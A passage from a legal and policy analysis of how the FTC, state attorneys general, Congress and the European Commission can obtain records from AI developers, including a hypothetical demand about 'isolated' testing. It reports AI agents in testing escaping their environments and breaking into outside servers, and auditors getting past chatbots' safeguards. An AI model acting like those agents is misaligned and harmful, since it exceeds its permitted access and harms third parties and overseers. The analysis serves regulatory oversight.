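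California also has a narrower power well suited to safety marketing. Section 17508 of its Business and Professions Code requires businesses to supply the evidence behind factual advertising claims when the attorney general asks for it in writing. The section specifically includes claims comparing a product's safety with that of other products. If a developer advertised its model as safer than its rivals', the attorney general could ask for the supporting tests without first alleging that the claim was false. The attorney general must make the request within a year of the last day the company made the claim.

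Texas's consumer protection division can send its own civil investigative demand to anyone who may have documents relevant to a possible violation. Destroying or withholding records to avoid compliance is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas and Ohio in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so new officials will decide how to use these powers in those states.

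Arizona's investigation of AI companies is criminal, so prosecutors may be able to obtain records through a grand jury. Witnesses in a criminal case have more reason to invoke their right against self-incrimination, which could make testimony harder to get than documents.

### The European Commission's powers over models

The EU AI Act regulates safety more directly than US consumer protection law does. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as those from major cyberattacks or AI acting outside human control. The European Commission can therefore ask whether a developer's testing was adequate without finding a customer who was misled. Its AI Office, which supervises these providers, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

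*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If a provider ignores the request or answers it incompletely, the Commission can impose a fine itself. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with more than €500 million in turnover, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC has to obtain a court order before anyone can be punished for ignoring a civil investigative demand (CID).

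Article 91 covers fewer parties than a CID because it applies only to model providers. The Commission could use it to ask OpenAI for an evaluator's report, but not to demand the evaluator's own notes. It also does not let the Commission question employees under oath. The AI Office can conduct interviews and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those powers would be of limited use for an incident involving a model in internal testing.

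European regulators can get access to the model itself, a power with no close American equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

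Before August the Commission depended on the companies' consent. In May, OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Compulsory access would let experts check under controlled conditions whether a model still attacks outside systems. To learn what happened in July, they would also need the transcripts, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and permissions as well as the model.

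### What the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the summer's break-ins before announcing them, an official said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission then used its new powers on 29 August to send two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data, Mondaq reported.

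The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Five days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's account gives no details of what the disclosures lacked.

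The October reports probably describe the August requests. Virkkunen's October summary of what the requests covered matches the August safety set, and in November she mentioned only the August requests and a further set of questions that the Commission had sent on 6 November. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the AI Office acted on the advice of an expert panel that met on 9 October, so a separate October request remains possible.

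Virkkunen explained that the Commission asked the November questions because it still lacked a complete picture, even though the companies had answered the August requests and filed incident reports. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen also said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

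The threat of a fine does little to bring to light incidents that a developer has not found, so it is useful to ask the developer about changes in its practices. The answer could show whether it now searches its records more thoroughly.

The companies may also dispute whether the AI Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face.

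The Act's text offers some support to both sides. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. But the exclusion in Article 2 is explicit and makes no exception for a test that goes wrong. The Commission's position would be easier to defend for a model that was already on sale when the test took place. The Commission would have to ask which models those were, as it did in November.

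### Congress after 3 January 2027

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony on any subject Congress could legislate on. It does not need to suspect a violation, so it could ask about catastrophic risk, unreleased models or incidents that harmed no consumer. But the Supreme Court repeated in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that Congress may not use a subpoena to try someone for wrongdoing.

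Recipients of a congressional subpoena have fewer ways to object than recipients of a civil investigative demand (CID). Under *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), courts will not block a subpoena that falls within Congress's legitimate legislative work. A company that considers a subpoena improper usually has to refuse to comply and defend itself afterwards.

Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. In 2027 a Democratic committee would have to rely on President Trump's Justice Department. A federal statute also allows the Senate to ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against private parties. The House has no equivalent statute and would have to sue on its own authority.

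Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, and of the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). By Lau and colleagues' count, they will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Until then they rely mainly on letters. In November, 27 House Democrats wrote to 12 technology contractors about their work for the Department of Homeland Security, and the contractors were free not to reply. From January, a Democratic committee chair could follow such a letter with a subpoena.

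The plans announced for AI safety are less definite than the talk of subpoenas. On election day a social media user suggested "televised trials" of technology executives, and Senator Ed Markey replied that someone would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Committees can televise hearings, but the Supreme Court ruled out trials by Congress in *Mazars*. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups have also signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. This would overlap with the FTC's investigation, though Congress would not need to show that anyone had deceived consumers.

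Senator Maggie Hassan, incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, said one of its first hearings would examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She has already obtained evidence without a subpoena by asking the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to test Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT covertly. Its investigators got past the safeguards on all four after less than 12 hours of testing on each and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The tests show how released products behaved in a few trials, but to learn whether the companies already knew about the weaknesses, the committee would need their internal records.

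Legislation could make some of those records available without a subpoena each time. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

Democrats have not decided which committee would lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. A caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power, so it will depend on what its members' contacts in industry and government are willing to tell them.

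## Writing the demand: from a safety claim to the records that test it

FTC lawyers who draft a civil investigative demand (CID) work backwards from what the agency would have to prove in court. The legal tests for deception and unfairness are a better starting point than a general request about safety, because each part of those tests must be proved with particular records. If the lawyers asked OpenAI or Anthropic for every document about safety, they would receive mostly research papers, and if they asked only for "safety incidents", the company would decide what counted as one.

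### What the FTC must show for deception

The FTC (1983) explained its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The agency does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

The wording of an express claim settles its meaning. To interpret an implied claim, FTC staff look at the whole page or advertisement and may also need a consumer survey. The company's drafts can help, because the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company intended it. If a marketing brief told writers to reassure customers that agents cannot get out of their test environments, the company would struggle to argue that the published page meant something narrower.

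Deception by omission is harder to prove. Leaving something out is deceptive only if customers needed the information to avoid being misled by a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation, not merely if it would have been useful. A developer that never mentions a failed test may therefore have deceived nobody, unless it said or implied something that the failure contradicts.

The FTC also judges an advertisement by what its intended audience, such as doctors or children, would know and understand. The same safety claim could therefore be clear to a bank's security team but misleading to a teenager. If reasonable customers could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

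The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if it significantly involves health or safety. That presumption is strong for a promise that a chatbot is safe for children, but weaker for an implied claim about how a developer contains its tests, since a customer may not care what happens on a test server. Staff could show that the implied claim is material with sales emails in which customers asked about containment, or with evidence that customers paid more because of it.

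### Evidence before the claim, and the Workado case

A company that makes an objective claim about its product implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. Under the FTC's 1984 statement on substantiation, a company breaks the law if it lacks that basis when it makes the claim, even if the claim later proves true. A company that says "tests prove" must have the tests. If a claim doesn't specify the evidence behind it, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by weighing the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

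The standard is higher for claims about safety features. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* warns advertisers that they need competent and reliable scientific evidence for such claims. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek civil penalties from one that knew the agency had already found the same conduct unlawful. It sends companies notices like this one to establish that knowledge.

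The FTC may consider evidence gathered after a claim when deciding whether to sue, how broad an order should be, or whether the earlier evidence was adequate. But the company cannot substitute it for evidence it lacked when it made the claim. Staff therefore need to ask what the company relied on and when it obtained each item.

The FTC applied these rules to an AI product in its case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy, but according to the FTC's *Complaint*, it had neither built nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on abstracts of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado relied on the students' results for academic text but sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

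The students had also tested other kinds of text and posted the results online. On a mix of non-academic human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", which is somewhat unfair, because a coin would also wrongly flag half of the human writing. It is fairer to compare the advertised figure with the 74.5% accuracy, which is still too low to support Workado's claim.

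The FTC finalized its settlement with Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). The settlement barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to keep the evidence it used. The proposed terms also required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). A similar term in an order against a developer would make some of the developer's test evidence public.

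A safety claim can go wrong in the same way as Workado's accuracy claim. A developer might test a model that can only answer questions, then cite the results when it sells an agent that can also run commands. This claim would be harder to disprove than Workado's, which gave a number that publicly available results contradicted. "Tested for safety" has no agreed measure, and the developer usually holds any contrary results. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for reliable evidence of AI performance are still developing. A useful demand would therefore cover the developer's own criteria for passing a test and any changes it made to them after seeing the results.

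### Unfairness after the Rytr decision

The FTC could bring an unfairness case against a developer that says nothing about safety, because unfairness does not depend on what the developer claims. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

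In December 2025 the FTC applied the test strictly when it withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador wrote that the original complaint contained no facts showing that anyone had been injured or was likely to be. They said it also didn't show that any harm outweighed the tool's benefits, such as helping people draft honest reviews.

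The two commissioners also rejected the argument that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others. They accepted that a supplier can be liable in at least three situations:

- it gives sellers deceptive marketing material to use on consumers
- its product is inherently deceptive
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law

The complaint against Rytr said that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew they were false.

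Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. That slightly overstates the decision, since the statute also covers likely injury and the commissioners left open claims on that basis. The decision also concerns what the FTC must put in a complaint, so staff can still send a civil investigative demand to find out whether anyone was injured.

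Records of what a model could do if misused would not support a case on their own. A regulator's staff would also need to ask for abuse reports, account bans and monitoring alerts to show what the developer knew about particular customers. This gives developers a reason to monitor less, because one that monitors its users carefully will hold more evidence against itself.

### Whether harm to outsiders is consumer injury

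In the 2026 incidents, agents targeted Hugging Face, a police department and government agencies, which were not customers misled by a sales pitch. But the FTC Act does not define "consumer", and courts have read the word broadly. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a company had let users create cheques without verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. A federal appeals court held it liable for unfairness because of the harm to the account holders, even if they had never dealt with the company. In *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), a federal trial court accepted that small businesses and nonprofits could be consumers.

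The FTC could therefore argue that a business is a consumer if a developer's agent breaks into its servers. The argument would be stronger for individuals whose personal data the agent took, and weaker for a police department.

The injury must also be substantial. A murder tip in a spam folder and 20 unprocessed visa applications probably do not qualify. A break-in might qualify if the victim had to rebuild its systems or the agent copied customers' data. To find out, the FTC would need records of what the agent accessed, copied and changed, and the victim's account of its costs.

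The FTC could also argue that the practice was likely to cause injury even if a particular incident caused none. Anthropic found three breaches in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. The company could call that rate low, but the FTC could answer that a developer running hundreds of thousands of tests should expect more breaches, and that some will do more damage.

The victims could not have avoided the harm because they did not know about the tests. The main dispute would probably be over the tests' benefits. Testing whether an agent can hack is useful, but a developer might learn the same thing without giving the agent a route to the real internet. Staff would want to know what closing that route would have cost and whether anyone had proposed it.

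An incident may be easier to use as evidence of deception. If a developer told paying customers that its agents could not leave the test environment, a break-in shows that the claim was false. The FTC would not have to persuade a court that the victim of the break-in was a consumer.

| What the FTC must show | Records to request |
|---|---|
| Deception: a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead | All published versions with dates, drafts, approvals, internal findings that contradict them |
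| Deception: a reasonable consumer's understanding | Customer research, sales presentations, complaints showing confusion |
| Deception: materiality | Customers' questions about safety, studies of why they bought, pricing memos |
| Lack of substantiation | Tests the company relied on, their conditions and dates, criteria for passing |
| Unfairness: substantial injury, actual or likely | Transcripts, access logs, victims' costs, frequency of similar events |
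| Unfairness: not reasonably avoidable | Notices to users and affected outsiders, available settings |
| Unfairness: not outweighed by benefits | Purpose of the practice, safer alternatives considered, their cost |

### The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI

The FTC's 2023 CID to OpenAI is the best public guide to how FTC staff might turn these tests into questions. The Washington Post published a redacted copy on 13 July 2023. It was 20 pages long, according to Compliance Week's *FTC questions OpenAI over ChatGPT data security practices*, compared with more than 50 reported for each of the October 2026 demands. Alston & Bird noted that the Post appears to have published only part of the document, so the lengths may not be comparable.

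FTC staff asked OpenAI 49 questions, many with several parts, and requested 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). They wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken the law in how it handled personal data, or through practices that risked harming consumers, including their reputations. The inquiry into consumer harm covered false statements by ChatGPT about real people.

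Summaries by Frankfurt Kurnit and other law firms show that the FTC asked for:

- advertisements and public statements about the products' capabilities and accuracy
- statements about the products' limitations and risks
- research into how well consumers understood the products
- descriptions of how OpenAI marketed them to businesses
- policies for assessing risk and safety before release
- complaints that the models had caused harms listed in the GPT-4 system card

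Together, these requests let staff compare what OpenAI told people with what it knew. OpenAI's system card had listed "safety challenges", including false output, disinformation, and help with weapons and cyberattacks, and FTC staff used that list to ask for complaints about specific cases. This request was particularly well designed, because a company can hardly object that a category is too vague if it wrote the category itself. But staff who rely only on a system card will miss any risk the developer left out, so they also need questions of their own.

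ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* (2023) suggested that the FTC asked the safety questions both to learn about a new technology and to find evidence that contradicted OpenAI's public statements or showed harm to consumers. The firm also thought the agency might hold a developer liable for a tool that made data breaches easy. The Rytr decision has since made such a case harder, unless the developer knew or had reason to know what its customers were doing.

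The FTC's 2023 questions would not be enough to investigate the incidents of 2026. The summaries mostly describe questions about what a chatbot said and how OpenAI handled data. The request most relevant to agents concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text to make a model ignore its rules. To investigate a break-in by an agent, the FTC would also need the task instructions, the agent's permissions and the transcript.

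Republican senator Ted Cruz criticized the 2023 demand in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023). He argued that the FTC had traditionally acted on harm from a product's use rather than on its design, and he raised free speech objections. He also asked whether the FTC had evidence of a violation before it sent the CID. The statute requires only reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant material, not evidence of a violation. His point about design has more support, since the commission later used similar reasoning in Rytr.

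No outcome of the investigation is publicly known. The FTC closes many investigations without taking action and only sometimes publishes a letter saying so. Its silence could mean that OpenAI's answers satisfied the staff, that the evidence was too weak for a case, or that the agency's priorities changed with its leadership.

### A hypothetical claim about isolated testing

Consider a hypothetical developer whose website tells business customers, "We test every model in an isolated environment before release." The page goes up on 1 March. On 10 May an agent in a test connects to another company's server, and the page stays unchanged until September. The FTC could ask for these records:

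- the claim: each version of the page, its drafts and the names of the people who approved it
- the audience: sales presentations, answers to customers' security questionnaires and any research on what customers thought "isolated" meant
- the network configuration: firewall rules and permitted addresses for each test environment, the date of every change and logs of outgoing connections
- earlier escape reports: tickets, chat messages, warnings from evaluators and transcripts of runs in which a model reached something outside
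- knowledge: who received each report, when they received it and whether they later worked on the page

The parties would probably argue first about the word "isolated". An engineer may call an environment isolated even if it can download software from one approved server. A customer may think the word means no outside connection. If the customer's reading is reasonable, the claim has to be true in that sense too.

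The claim would be true if every test environment lacked a route out and the logs showed no outside connections. A single environment with an open route would make it false, because the developer wrote "every". The claim would still be false if the cause was an honest mistake in the firewall settings, though that might persuade the FTC to accept a milder settlement.

Now suppose that nobody had checked the environments before 1 March, but an audit in June found that all of them had been sealed on that date. The claim was true when the page went up, but the developer had no basis for making it. The FTC could treat it as unsubstantiated, though it might not think the case worth bringing. If the developer had kept no logs, the agency might be unable to prove that a model got out, and the developer might be unable to show why it believed that none could.

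The records could also show that the developer checked properly in March and that someone opened a route in May. The claim would then have been true and well supported at first, but become false while customers were still reading it. The FTC would want to know when the people responsible for the page heard about the escape. It could prove deception without that date, but a company has a much weaker defence if it leaves a claim online after learning it is false.

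The wording of the request matters as much as the choice of records. If the FTC asked for all "escapes", the developer could leave out a run in which the agent used a connection that the developer's staff had opened by mistake. A request for every run in which a model contacted a computer outside the company's control would cover that run. The developer might have to search a huge number of transcripts, so FTC staff might start with the connection logs and ask for transcripts only where the logs show an outside contact.

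### Safety warnings as evidence and as claims

AI developers publish unusually stark warnings about their own products. A warning can protect a developer from a charge of deception if customers see it when they need it. For example, a notice that an agent may take unrequested actions could appear when the user switches the agent on. The same words deep in an S-1 or a system card would protect the developer much less. In its 1983 statement, the FTC noted that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many readers see only the headline. A buried warning may also hurt the developer, because it shows that the company knew of a danger its marketing played down.

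A regulator could also argue that a warning exaggerates. Critics of AI companies say that calling models dangerous is a way to advertise them as powerful, and Ferguson's complaint about "anthropomorphizing" suggests that he may be sympathetic to this view. Materiality would be difficult to establish because warnings normally put customers off. The FTC would have to explain how an exaggerated warning led people to buy something or otherwise changed what they did.

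It could do that if the warning was also a claim about capability. Suppose a developer said its model was so good at finding software flaws that only approved companies could use it, then charged them a high price. If the developer's own tests showed ordinary performance, those customers would have paid for an ability the model lacked. The relevant records would be the test scores, comparisons with cheaper models and internal discussions of why the company restricted access.

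Predictions of catastrophe are different because they are mostly opinions. The FTC generally does not challenge an opinion if consumers understand its source and limits. But it can act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents the basis for it. What executives believed when they issued the warning would therefore matter more than whether the catastrophe is likely, and an investigator would look for internal forecasts and messages that show those beliefs.

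The FTC also has authority only over commercial speech. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) said it traditionally decides what is commercial using factors from its 1988 decision in *R.J. Reynolds*. In that case, the cigarette maker had run a newspaper advertisement, written like an opinion article, that disputed research linking smoking to heart disease. A system card has a fair chance of counting as commercial because it describes a named product the developer is selling. An executive's essay calling for regulation is much less likely to count, and a demand aimed at it would invite a First Amendment challenge.

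The evidence so far seems to favor the view that danger was understated rather than exaggerated. Anthropic considered its summer incidents more serious than anything in its earlier system cards, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that it had been exaggerating. The internal records might still show that particular statements were inflated.

Before choosing a theory, staff can demand the evidence behind every public statement about a model's dangers, whether reassuring or alarming. If they asked only about the alarming statements, developers would learn that it is safer to say nothing, and customers would lose warnings that may be accurate.

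### The states' subpoena and lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general were already examining OpenAI's safety claims before the FTC's 2026 investigation became public. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards and more rigorous testing of chatbots (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

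The full list of states behind the subpoena is not public. Particle's *Coalition of State Attorneys General Subpoenas OpenAI*, an aggregator's summary, said that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, led the coalition. It said the states had asked for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, children and older users, internal policies, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Records on engagement and sycophancy could show whether a developer knew that features that kept people talking also put some of them at risk.

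On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reported that "at least eight" states had sued. Florida had already sued in June, which brings the total to nine. New York did not sue in October.

Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. They say the chatbot can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that some complaints focus on marketing to children under 13. The states also cite the summer's cybersecurity incidents as evidence of how OpenAI manages risk.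 OpenAI answered that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different age groups. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The states allege that OpenAI knowingly misled the public (Field, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*). Internal records would be the best evidence of that, but news reports on the complaints do not mention any obtained by subpoena. The reported allegations rest on material available without a subpoena, such as OpenAI's marketing, lawsuits by bereaved families and published accounts of the incidents.

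By contrast, when 33 states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users, they quoted the company's internal documents, though much of the quoted material was blacked out at first. The states suing OpenAI may not have received its records in time, or may not have taken part in the June subpoena. They can now seek the records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial.

The states may need them for the most ambitious remedy they want. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they have asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Proof that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT would support an order to correct its marketing, but it would not establish how a judge should decide whether a model is aligned, or why a consumer protection case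 should control research on unreleased models.

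## When the recipient objects: negotiation, petitions and court

A company may hand over much less than the FTC asked for in a CID, even a carefully drafted one. It can negotiate with staff, petition the commissioners and then argue its case before a judge. The FTC cannot send officers to collect the records, and a company that ignores a CID risks punishment only if it then disobeys a court order.

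### Deadlines after the demand arrives

The FTC's procedural rules appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023). The table applies these rules to the demands of 14 October 2026, assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic received the demands that day and got no extensions.

| Step | Deadline | Date for the October demands |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with FTC staff | 14 days after receipt, or before the petition deadline if that comes sooner | 28 October |
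| Petition to quash or limit the demand | 20 days after service, or before the date for handing over records if that comes sooner | 3 November |
| Commission's ruling | 40 days after the petition | 13 December, for a petition filed on 3 November |
| FTC's request for a court order | None, but the date for handing over records must have passed | The FTC decides |

The duty to keep records can begin before a demand arrives. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun. A developer that expects an inquiry should therefore stop automatically deleting chat messages and agent transcripts. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about this inquiry by 30 September.

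Under the FTC's rules, a recipient no longer has to preserve records for a demand if FTC staff have not written to the recipient for 12 months. If staff stopped writing to OpenAI after the 2023 demand, that demand may no longer require the company to keep records, though lawsuits against OpenAI probably do.

At the meeting, the company must provide people who understand its records, including someone familiar with its electronic systems. For a developer, that person might be an engineer who knows where the transcripts are, how long the company keeps them and how to search them. The FTC's *Rules of Practice* (2012) made the meeting a condition of petitioning, and the commissioners will normally consider only objections that the company raised at the meeting.

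Senior staff can narrow a demand without a vote of the commissioners, but they must approve the change in writing. They might limit a request for messages to those of 20 employees, or accept summaries in place of raw logs. They can also give a company more time if it has made satisfactory progress. These agreements are normally private. A company could truthfully announce that it had complied in full after staff had dropped half of their requests.

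If the talks fail, the company can file a petition to quash, which asks the FTC to limit or withdraw the demand. The petition can be up to 5,000 words long and must contain every objection. Filing it pauses the deadline for the parts of the demand that the company challenges, but the company must still comply with the rest. FTC staff can send the commissioners a reply without showing it to the company.

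The commissioners who rule on the petition lead the FTC, which issued the demand, and one of them signed it. A petition is therefore more useful for preparing for court than for persuading the FTC. Courts have often refused to hear objections that a recipient did not first raise with the agency.

Petitions also become public, apart from any confidential parts. The FTC's *Civil Investigative Demand to American Academy of Pediatrics Dated January 15, 2026* shows that the Academy attached the CID as an exhibit when it petitioned against it in 2026. If OpenAI or Anthropic did the same, outsiders could read what the FTC had asked for. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when its deadline arrived, which gave it a strong reason to negotiate quietly.

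### Enforcement in court and the Morton Salt test

Under section 20 of the FTC Act, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce its demand in any district where the recipient resides or does business. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers almost everywhere in the country, so the agency has a wide choice of courts. The judge decides only whether the FTC may have the records, not whether the company broke the law.

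The test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had won a court decree against a group of salt producers and later ordered them to report in detail on how they were obeying it. Two of them argued that the agency had no power to ask. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order and set three conditions for such demands:

- the inquiry is within the agency's authority
- the demand is not too indefinite
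- the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry

The justices added that an agency may check whether a company is obeying the law even if its only motive is "nothing more than official curiosity". They also expected a company to ask the FTC for reasonable changes before complaining to a court, and the salt producers had not asked.

Most objections that an FTC demand is too broad fail because judges measure relevance against the inquiry as the FTC defines it. In *FTC v. Invention Submission* (1992), a federal appeals court compared the demand with the commissioners' resolution and held that the agency's view of relevance stands unless it is obviously wrong. If the October demands rest on the FTC's ten-year resolution on AI products and services, almost any record about a model's safety could be relevant. A developer might object that an internal research model was never on sale, but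 the FTC could answer that the developer had used tests of that model to support claims about a product.

The FTC's power to demand documents has limits. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the Supreme Court refused to let the agency search a year of two companies' correspondence with their wholesale customers in the hope of finding something. A request for every message Anthropic employees had sent about AI would be similarly speculative and would cover most of the company's messages. FTC staff can avoid the problem by limiting requests to particular incidents, claims and dates.

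A company cannot refuse to produce records on the ground that they might incriminate it, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), although an individual witness can sometimes refuse for that reason.

### Legal advice, incident reports and the Capital One ruling

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a company asks for or receives legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the company must report that an agent left its test environment, the company can withhold the email. It must still hand over the transcript of the run, even if the engineer attached a copy, and FTC staff can ask the engineer what the agent did.

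A company that withholds a document must describe it in a log for FTC staff, giving the title or file name, date, authors, recipients, and reason for withholding it. The log can be useful evidence. In the earlier example of the developer that advertised isolated testing, suppose the log showed that an engineer had sent the company's lawyer a file called "outside connection" two days after the agent got out. The FTC could argue that the company had known about the escape for months before it changed its website.

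Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is meant to let lawyers prepare a case without handing their work to the other side. It may not cover a report on a safety incident, because a company has to investigate an incident to fix the problem even if no one sues.

The leading warning to companies came after a hacker stole data on about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank, in 2019. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do essentially the same work but report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. The bank refused, saying Mandiant had written it for the lawyers.

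In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. The bank could not show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if a lawsuit had been unlikely. It had first paid Mandiant from a budget for business expenses, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

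Other judges have protected similar reports. In a 2017 case against Experian, a credit reporting company, a federal court in California accepted that lawyers had commissioned Mandiant's report to prepare for litigation, partly because Experian's incident team had not received the full version. The retailer Target ran two investigations after its breach, one to understand and fix it and another to advise its lawyers. In 2015, a court protected most of the lawyers' material because the customers could learn how the breach happened from other records.

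Anthropic would struggle to withhold the report of its July search under the reasoning in *Capital One*. It began the search because OpenAI had announced a break-in, and it published the results. A judge would probably conclude that the company would have done the same work even with no prospect of a lawsuit. If its lawyers ran a separate review, their notes on which incidents created legal risk would be better protected. The transcripts would not be protected, because the company's systems recorded them during testing, before there was an incident to sue over.

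The uncertainty may affect what companies write down. If a frank report can end up with a regulator, lawyers may tell engineers to explain an incident's causes by phone instead. Wider protection would encourage franker reports, but it would also let a company hide its best account of an incident by having a law firm commission it. Target's approach is a reasonable compromise because investigators can still request an engineering report.

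### Trade secrets and the cost of searching

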